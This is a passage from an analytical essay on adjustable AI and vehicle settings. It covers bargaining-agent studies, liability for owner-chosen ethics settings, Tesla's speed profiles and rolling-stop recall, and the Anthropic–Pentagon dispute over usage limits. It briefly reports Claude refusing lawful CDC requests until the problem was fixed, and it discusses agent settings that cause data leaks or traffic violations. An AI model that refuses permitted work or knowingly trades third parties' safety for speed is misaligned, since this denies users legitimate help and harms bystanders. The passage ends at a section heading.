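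Sandel illustrates the second objection with an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini at Israeli day-care centers. Several of the centers introduced a small fine for parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, apparently because parents started to treat the fine as a fee for a service. When the centers dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late. A surcharge on an AI setting that favors the buyer could have the same effect, since a firm that has paid for the setting may feel entitled to use it.

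The day-care result suggests that a low charge can be worse than none, which is a problem if regulators have to guess how much harm a setting does. It doesn't refute the idea of charging for external costs, because the fine was small. A charge equal to the full harm would have deterred more parents or paid the staff properly for waiting.

### When the better agent just bargains better

Customers can pay for a more capable system as well as for one with different values. Two agents may be equally honest and have the same instructions, but one may still be better at getting money out of the other.

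In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. Every buyer's agent was told to get the lowest price it could, and every seller's agent to make the most profit, so the agents in each role differed in ability but not in what they were asked to value.

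To measure what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared prices in the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing of models they studied. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, played both sides, the average price was $1,423,090. The average was 2.09% higher when GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, and 14.13% lower when GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller. The seller's profit must have fallen by more than 14.13%, because the wholesale cost stayed the same.

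Besides bargaining badly, the weak models overspent more often. GPT-3.5 went over its user's budget in 6.25% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.76%, compared with 1.69% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents told the seller how much they could spend and then accepted a price above retail. These are old models, and current ones may not make such basic mistakes. But the pattern also held across six sizes of Qwen2.5, where the larger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

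Anthropic's Project Deal found a similar gap with newer models and real belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku and $18.63 to Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once across those two runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

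Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect in that market, so a rule limited to settings would not cover the main way people gained at each other's expense.

Unequal ability is still easier to defend than unequal values. A better negotiator mostly moves money from one side to the other, whereas a leak hurts people without giving anyone an equal gain. The other side can also refuse the deal. People have long accepted that some can afford better lawyers, though they don't accept lawyers who lie to the court. Similarly, a stronger model can fairly get a better price through better market information, but inventing a rival bidder is dishonest whether the model is cheap or expensive.

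But small differences can add up, and they may favor people who already have more. Suppose a better agent costs $240 a year and saves its user 2.09% on everything it buys. It pays for itself only if the user spends more than about $11,500 a year on things with a negotiable price. A family that spends $5,000 would save only about $105, so it would make sense for them to keep the weaker agent and continue paying higher prices. A large retailer could easily afford the upgrade. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, many of which are presumably much smaller than Walmart.

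*Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that come from having no AI agent, a worse one or fewer of them. The number of agents could matter as much as their quality. A landlord with a thousand agents can contest every deposit, while each tenant has to decide whether theirs is worth a fight. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) agrees that people with weaker agents lose out, but leaves open whether this is worse than the inequality people already face. Agents could also help ordinary people, for instance by reducing online platforms' power over them.

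That paper mentions two remedies that others have proposed. One is a baseline service, which is the decent minimum again, with a competent agent in place of basic medical care. It wouldn't make bargaining equal, because the outcome depends on how good each side's agent is compared with the other's. A shopper with a basic agent pays more when the shop upgrades its agent, whereas a patient with basic care recovers just as well if somebody else has a nicer hospital room. The other proposal is to let agents deal only with agents of similar ability. This would address the gap directly, but a family can't always avoid the one electricity company in its area, even if that company has a better agent.

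A better agent can also benefit the other side. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people traded with one another in games where a good exchange could benefit both sides, and some could hand their turns to an AI delegate. Trades the AI proposed created more total value, and people who didn't use the delegate gained more on average than those who used it in the same games. One likely reason is that the delegate made modest offers that were easy to accept.

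The agents in Zhu and colleagues' study negotiated only over price, so every dollar one side gained came from the other. Most real negotiations mix shared and competing interests. A supplier and a supermarket, for example, can both gain from a better delivery schedule but still have to split the savings. How much a stronger agent takes from the other side therefore depends partly on what it is bargaining over, and partly on whether its developer trained it to look for trades that help both sides or just to get the best price.

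## Who answers for the harm a customer's setting causes?

When a setting that favors the owner injures somebody else, the injured person could demand compensation from the owner or from the company that offered the setting. The company has an incentive to blame the owner. The Conversation's *Self driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* suggests that victims might sue a carmaker that gave its customers no choice, and that the carmaker could shift liability by letting owners decide how the car behaves in an accident. A seller of AI agents could similarly argue that the firm is responsible for the leak because it chose the "fast" setting.

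### Offering the setting

Lin (2014) doubts that letting owners choose the settings would free the manufacturer from liability. He imagines a car with settings for saving rich people over poor ones, or men over women. He thinks a victim could sue the manufacturer both for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting the owner run it when someone like her would predictably get hurt.

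Lin applies the same reasoning to settings that protect the passenger, because he doubts that self-love is very different from indifference toward other people. That comparison is debatable, since the law lets people put their own lives first in some emergencies, but his argument about the manufacturer doesn't depend on it. The developer of the coding agent wrote the fast setting, and the firm could choose a 1% leak rate only because the developer offered it.

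The setting may also expose the owner to more blame. A driver who panics and swerves into a stranger has an excuse, but an owner who decided in advance that strangers should be hit first does not. Lin calls the resulting harm premeditated, in an important sense, if the owner foresaw it, and compares the difference to the one between manslaughter and murder. For most owners, recklessness seems a better fit than murder, because they know that their car will probably never face such a choice. The coding firm has a weaker claim that it expected no harm, because at a 1% leak rate, 1,000 jobs are almost certain to produce at least one leak.

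A manufacturer could be sued for offering no settings as well as for offering them. Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014) quotes the argument that if a decision involves deep moral commitments, failing to get the user's informed consent could count as a product defect. But consent protects the passenger, and a court could require it without allowing the passenger to endanger pedestrians.

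Lin also considers limiting manufacturers' liability by law, as some countries do for vaccines. The United States pairs that protection with a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines. Without a similar fund, protecting AI developers from lawsuits would leave third parties with only the customer to sue.

### When nobody is responsible

*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) is more favorable to adjustable settings. A responsibility gap exists when people could have prevented a serious harm but nobody is to blame for it. In the paper's example, thunderstorms are so rare that officials don't require builders to install lightning rods. Lightning then kills people in a building. A rod would have saved them, but the builder broke no rule and the officials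 relied on good evidence.

Self-driving cars could create the same kind of gap. If society lets companies sell them without considering how they distribute harm, the programmers have neglected no duty, and the passengers can't control what the car does. Soltanzadeh and colleagues think settings would narrow the gap by giving people control, with manufacturers responsible for including the settings and users for what they chose. They compare this to bike helmets, whose invention gave manufacturers a duty to make them safe and riders a duty to wear them. They would still let regulators prohibit some settings, such as those that discriminate by race or gender, because they think protecting others from harm matters more than respecting the user's choice.

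This is a good argument for having somebody choose the setting, but it doesn't show that the customer should. A mandatory setting would also narrow the gap, because the legislature or manufacturer that chose it would be responsible. Users have real control only if they know what a setting does, so a firm that chooses the fast setting without ever seeing its leak rate has little real control.

Soltanzadeh and colleagues discuss moral responsibility, but a victim usually needs money as well. An owner who is entirely to blame may be unable to pay for a lifetime of medical care.

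### Pleading necessity

Criminal law sometimes excuses people who hurt others to save themselves. Contissa and colleagues find that the rules for this defense, called necessity, vary by country but share two requirements. The defendant must have faced a present danger of serious injury that he didn't voluntarily cause and couldn't otherwise avoid, and the harm he did must be proportionate to that danger.

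They apply the defense to the same three emergencies as their Ethical Knob. In each row of this table, the car goes straight.

| Who dies | Who would die if the car swerved | Driver deciding on the spot | Programmer deciding in advance | Owner who set the knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Justified | Doubtful | Not justified |
| One pedestrian | The person in the car | Excused by necessity | Depends on the country | Possibly excused by necessity |
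| Several pedestrians | The person in the car | Excused by necessity | Not justified | Possibly excused by necessity |

In the top row, the driver benefits from the distinction between killing someone and letting others die. A programmer or owner can't rely on that distinction, because choosing the car's path in advance means deliberately choosing who dies, whether or not the car swerves.

In the other two rows, the programmer would have difficulty pleading necessity because she isn't in danger. Some legal systems may allow the plea when people act to save somebody else, but this is controversial. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio argues that the law doesn't generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save other people. The owner also decides in advance, but his own life is at risk.

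If a programmer builds a car that always kills several pedestrians to save its passenger, Contissa and colleagues think no legal system could justify her choice. If she adds a knob and the owner turns it to egoistic, the car kills the same pedestrians, but perhaps nobody has committed a crime. Contissa and colleagues see this as an advantage because it could make self-driving cars easier to sell, but it doesn't help the pedestrians. A company might also sell every car in egoistic mode and count on owners to leave it there, although an owner who never touched the knob can hardly be said to have chosen the setting.

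The owner's defense may also be weaker than it appears in the table. He is in no danger when he sets the knob at home, and he could avoid the problem by choosing impartial mode. Contissa and colleagues would answer that his life is at stake when the emergency comes, and that he anticipated this when he chose the setting. They are less confident about extreme settings and question whether a 2% risk to the owner could excuse killing a pedestrian.

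They agree with Lin that if the knob permits an illegal choice, the manufacturer or programmer is liable as well as the passenger. A manufacturer would therefore want to stop the knob at the legal limit, but could do so only if legislators or courts had made that limit clear enough.

The necessity defense would not help the coding firm, which is in no danger and only wants to save four hours. Even for car owners, it rules out only criminal punishment, so they might still have to pay damages.

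### Insuring a selfish car

Most car owners would pay those damages through insurance. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, or to cover less, because such settings make injuries to other people more likely. Higher premiums would discourage owners from choosing those settings, but reduced coverage could backfire, because the owner who chose the most dangerous setting might then have the least insurance to compensate an injured cyclist.

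The extra premium may be far too small to reflect the extra danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a selfish car passes cyclists closely 2,000 times a year and each pass adds a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one. That is 0.0002 extra deaths a year. At the $5.8 million the US government once assigned to a life, the expected harm is $1,160 a year. But if the owner's policy pays at most $25,000 per person, a typical legal minimum in the figures Anderson and Auffhammer collected, the insurer expects to pay only $5 more a year. The owner would hardly notice a $5 increase, and the insurer might not charge even that unless it knew which setting the car was using. It would need the car's own records, because an owner could choose impartial mode on the day the policy renewed and switch back the next morning.

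### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla already sells cars with a setting that trades the driver's time against other people's safety. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Drivers choose among profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes Tesla as saying that Mad Max, which appeared in October 2025, has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry.

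Some drivers soon reported that the mode could exceed posted speed limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, asked Tesla for information. NHTSA also called the human behind the wheel "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws, Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*. Tesla had reposted a message recommending the mode to people who were running late. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a list of problems with AI. In *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), it classifies a report on the mode as a hazard, not an incident, because the report described a plausible danger but no actual harm.

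NHTSA had opened a much larger investigation of FSD on October 7, before Mad Max came out. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), it covered about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports were about cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes, so these figures aren't evidence about Mad Max.

The investigation does help explain what "fully responsible" means. NHTSA used the same phrase about drivers in the very document that opened its investigation of Tesla. It wanted to know whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no chance to prevent a violation. So a manufacturer can be required to fix the car even when the driver deserves the ticket.

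Mad Max may be easier to defend on this theory than a sudden turn into oncoming traffic, because a driver who chose Mad Max knows roughly what to expect. But the investigation may not reveal much about the speed profiles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025) asked Tesla for 33 details about each incident, including the software version and whether the car had warned the driver. The driver's choice of profile wasn't one of them, though the vehicle logs NHTSA also requested might show it. By March 2026, NHTSA had two other FSD investigations open, into crashes in poor visibility and how Tesla reports crashes, according to Electrek.

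Mad Max was still available in late 2026. Tesla listed it in its August release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), and told drivers that they are responsible for the car's speed "at all times". According to the notes, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now changes the profile, whereas drivers used to set exactly how far above the limit the car could go.

In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), Fred Lambert describes being ticketed after that change. He had turned on FSD in Quebec to show it to two friends, using Standard, the middle profile. Less than two minutes later, the police stopped him for going 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Lambert accepts that he was responsible, but argues that if Tesla wants him to answer for the speed, it should let him set it. With the old control, he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit.

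Soltanzadeh and colleagues' reasoning implies that Tesla has moved in the wrong direction, because Lambert has as much responsibility as before but less control, although he could still have braked. People crossing that road would have had different preferences from his. A car at 65 km/h has 69% more kinetic energy than one at 50, and a car at 78 has 143% more. Lambert's preferred setting would have been safer for pedestrians than Tesla's, but it would still have meant speeding to save him time.

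European drivers may still have the control that Lambert misses. InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* cites reports from people who rode in European cars that the cars have a maximum speed and an adjustable offset instead of the profiles. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD in 2026 and also considers the driver responsible. In *Article 39*, Tesla asked for an exemption so that the car could sometimes exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, describes a narrower version, in which the car adapts to traffic if the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. The agency says even that departs from current law.

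### The rolling-stop recall

In 2022, Tesla had to withdraw an option that let its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software roll through all-way stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the car did this only if the driver had enabled it in the profile settings. The car also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

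Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted that there were "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but Tesla told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* that their cars had a safety defect.

Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, including any whose owners had never enabled rolling stops. The defect was therefore that the cars offered the option, which is very close to Lin's argument. Tesla agreed to the recall voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether Lin was right.

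Tesla had offered rolling stops for 15 months, but it decided on the recall ten days after first meeting NHTSA about them. Mad Max was still available about ten months after NHTSA asked about it. The reason for the different outcomes isn't obvious, since both features can break traffic laws and speeding is probably more dangerous than rolling through an empty intersection at walking pace. One difference is that people expect some speeding. Lambert says that the police in Quebec generally tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over the limit, whereas a driver either stops fully or doesn't.

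Tesla also described one feature more precisely than the other. According to Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs*, the "Assertive" profile came with a message that the car "may perform rolling stops", which plainly describes a traffic violation. Tesla described the other feature as having "higher speeds" than Hurry, without specifying any speed, legal or illegal. If regulators act mainly against settings that openly describe a violation, companies will have a reason to keep their descriptions vague. That would be bad for third parties, since people in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues cheated far more when they could state a vague goal than when they had to write out each false report.

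Holding the driver responsible also works only when there is a driver. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which drive themselves, exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and reports no crashes. If the allegation is true, a passenger can hardly be held responsible for the speed.

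A jury can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an older Tesla system. The car ran through an intersection and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing one of them. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury found him two thirds responsible and Tesla one third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The case didn't involve a speed profile, but the victims were third parties, and the jury still held Tesla partly liable even though the driver was obviously careless.

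### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or on the seller's servers. Free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

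A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, including misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. A manufacturer can foresee that customers will choose the settings it offers. A warning alone can't make an unsafe product safe, so a company couldn't rely on a release note that makes the driver responsible for the speed.

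A risky setting is a defect only if it makes the product less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, and the public accepts that some cars are faster than others. But anyone harmed by a defect can claim, including a pedestrian who never bought the product. Even if the driver's choice also contributed to the accident, the manufacturer would have to pay her in full and then try to recover some of the money from the driver. Her claim can be reduced only if she was partly at fault herself.

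The directive also helps victims who can't inspect the software. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, such as a log of the setting in use, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

This law would give the people in the coding firm's database much less protection. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of personal files, but not a violation of privacy by itself. If the fast setting erased a customer's family photos, she might have a claim against the agent's developer. If it published her medical records, she would usually have to rely on Europe's data protection law, and her claim would mainly be against the firm that held them. The firm would have to show that it wasn't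 responsible for the breach, which would be hard if its own records showed that it had chosen a setting with ten times the usual leak rate.

### Customers who configure AI software

An American lawsuit tests whether a software company can blame its customers' settings. Workday sells software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, an applicant who says the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main discrimination claims proceed, partly because Mobley had alleged that the software took part in decisions instead of just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether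 the software discriminates.

If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer's liability could depend on how much a setting leaves the AI system to decide. If a firm tells its agent to skip a particular security check, the developer could argue that its product merely followed instructions. That argument would be harder to make if the firm picked "fast" and left the agent to decide which checks to skip.

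A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault, so the developer and the firm could each blame the other.

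## Can a government insist on a version without the seller's limits?

A developer can avoid liability for a risky setting by refusing to sell it, but a powerful customer may not accept the refusal. In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding. These limits would mostly protect third parties, such as Americans whose records the government might search and civilians a weapon might mistake for soldiers.

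### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

The department already had a version of Claude with fewer limits than other customers got. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the department began using in March 2025. By January 2026, the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited the two disputed uses, and the department didn't treat that as a danger at first. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

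That fall, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every seller by ordering that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

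Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

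Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The talks continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, sent Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

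### A contract clause doesn't change the model

A usage term restricts the customer without changing how the model behaves. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy against the department. The company couldn't see the department's prompts, and Claude Gov's monitoring software couldn't block a request. If an officer had asked for something the policy prohibited, Claude might have done it, and Anthropic would probably not have found out. Similarly, if the seller of a coding agent forbade firms to use the fast setting on medical records, the ban wouldn't make the agent any more careful with them.

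Deleting the clause wouldn't have changed the model either. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a model can refuse a lawful request even if the contract allows it. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and its safeguards led it to refuse some of their prompts until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A more permissive contract alone would not have fixed it, and would not make Claude any better at distinguishing a soldier from a farmer.

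The department asked for a contract change, but much of its later argument was about the model's behavior. In court, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral judgments, regardless of the department's contractual rights. Judge Rita Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the blacklist by signing. If she is right, the "any lawful use" clause would not have given the department what it most wanted, confidence that Claude would follow its instructions.

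### Elected officials or the seller

The best argument for the government is that a software company shouldn't be able to forbid a lawful military operation, because voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the armed forces depend on its product.

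A government may also worry that the software won't be available when it needs it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under missile attack may not have time to call. Michael also said he came to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

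Voting gives much less protection to some of the people the two limits cover. Americans can vote out a government that spies on them, but only if they find out, and surveillance programs are usually secret. Foreign civilians near a target can't vote in American elections. Like Cara, the cyclist with no setting of her own, they bear a risk that somebody else chose. But they didn't elect Anthropic either, and it could loosen its limits without asking them, as it did when it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions.

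Anthropic's first argument was that Claude wasn't good enough. Amodei told Michael that it couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A manufacturer often knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, so a government should take this argument seriously. But it applies only until a later model is reliable enough. The department also tests each model before using it, so it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's opinion.

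The second argument was that the law hasn't kept up with what AI makes possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst needs an hour to assemble one person's profile from records the government can lawfully obtain. A thousand analysts working 2,000 hours a year could profile 2 million people annually, so covering all 340 million Americans would take 170 years. If 10,000 copies of an AI agent each needed a minute per profile, they would finish in 24 days. Each search could be as lawful as before. Profiling everyone was too expensive for anyone to try, so Congress may never have prohibited it. Congress is the obvious body to fix this, but until it does, a seller's refusal could be one of the few limits on such profiling.

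Anthropic's third argument was that it could choose what to sell, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth partly agreed, telling Anthropic that he had many other vendors. In her first ruling on the case, in March, Lin wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). The freedom to choose what it sells lets Anthropic avoid taking part in something it considers wrong, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

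### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defense purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
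| What they might do to the system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Emergency ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: let the exclusion continue |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27 but left the department free to stop using Claude. In August, she ruled that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business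 with Anthropic. It had also stopped relying on its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't change a model or shut it down once the department installs it.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The majority held that building in such restrictions could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well. According to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an installed model may not change, but the department will want newer ones and can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

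That reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since they all shape their next model through training. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. case, thought the 2018 law also required deception or subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's terms and becoming a national security threat. The majority could reply that Anthropic, unlike its replacement, had refused a term the department considered essential.

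The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won a large contract, so its refusal of the new term must have caused the exclusion. Lin relied on a complaint in the memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Amodei announced his refusal in public, so the timing doesn't show whether Hegseth was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity. The breadth of Hegseth's order is better evidence that he wanted to punish Anthropic. If the department only wanted software it could rely on, it had no need to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write advertisements. This argument is stronger against that wider ban than against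 the narrower exclusion that the D.C. court upheld.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and neither required the department to buy Claude. They also didn't decide whether the government could force Anthropic to supply a version without the limits, because Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act. So at the start of December 2026, the government could decline Anthropic's terms and keep Claude out of the department's supply chain, including its contractors' work on defense contracts. That puts strong pressure on the seller, but the seller can still refuse to remove the limits.

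The D.C. ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. court ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

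The department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) also describes early use of "military-tuned" models from the leading developers. Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic, particularly on Mythos, which it offers to vetted cyber defenders. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department.

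### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's agreement allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. The extracts OpenAI published bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's exclusion had no such condition. If the government's rules permit a weapon to act alone, OpenAI's clause wouldn't prohibit it. OpenAI said the agreement referred to the rules in force when OpenAI signed, so a later change in policy shouldn't weaken the protection.

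OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety software and run the models only in the cloud, with some of its own cleared staff involved. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater". He may be right that they would miss a lot, because a filter that sees one search at a time can't easily tell whether that search is part of a mass surveillance program. But if the filters work, OpenAI could have more practical control over the department than Anthropic did, because software can block a request that a contract clause can only prohibit. It would be odd for the department to accept that after objecting strongly to Anthropic's "veto power".

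### Federal rules on a model's values

The government has also set rules for how the models it buys should behave. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and that are politically neutral. Under the neutrality rule, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

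In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles in their contracts and to ask sellers for documents describing their models and acceptable uses. Under the order, a seller that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

Unlike in the Anthropic dispute, a developer may have to retrain the model or change its instructions to comply, rather than just delete a restriction on the customer. The order does let sellers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing information such as the model's instructions. The truthfulness rule should help third parties, such as people whose benefits claims officials assess using the model. The neutrality rule is harder to judge. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma", which many Americans would consider a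 partisan judgment. A developer that can't afford to maintain a separate government version might also give every customer the one that satisfies the current administration.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause that combined both kinds of demand. It would have let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of the seller's discretionary policies. Anthropic could have met the first demand by deleting its two exclusions. The second would also have required it to find out which lawful requests Claude refuses and train a version that accepts them.

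## Which settings should be open to choice, and who should decide?

The Trump administration is trying to shape AI systems through what it will buy. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) proposed a different arrangement, in which each user would choose a system's values "up to limits defined by society". OpenAI expected users to create systems whose answers many people, including its own staff, would strongly dislike. It wanted limits because unlimited customization would help malicious users and produce systems that mindlessly repeat what people already believe. But it thought that setting every limit itself would give one company too much power, so it wanted people who use or are affected by ChatGPT to have some influence.

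OpenAI has built much more of the customization than of the public control. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes how, by early 2024, customers could train OpenAI's models further on their own examples, build specialized assistants and let ChatGPT remember personal details. To involve the public, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in choosing rules democratically. OpenAI later published its Model Spec and asked for feedback, according to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*. These were consultations, and OpenAI still decides what goes into the Spec. In practice, the law and OpenAI's additions to it set the limits "defined by society".

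### Three layers of limits

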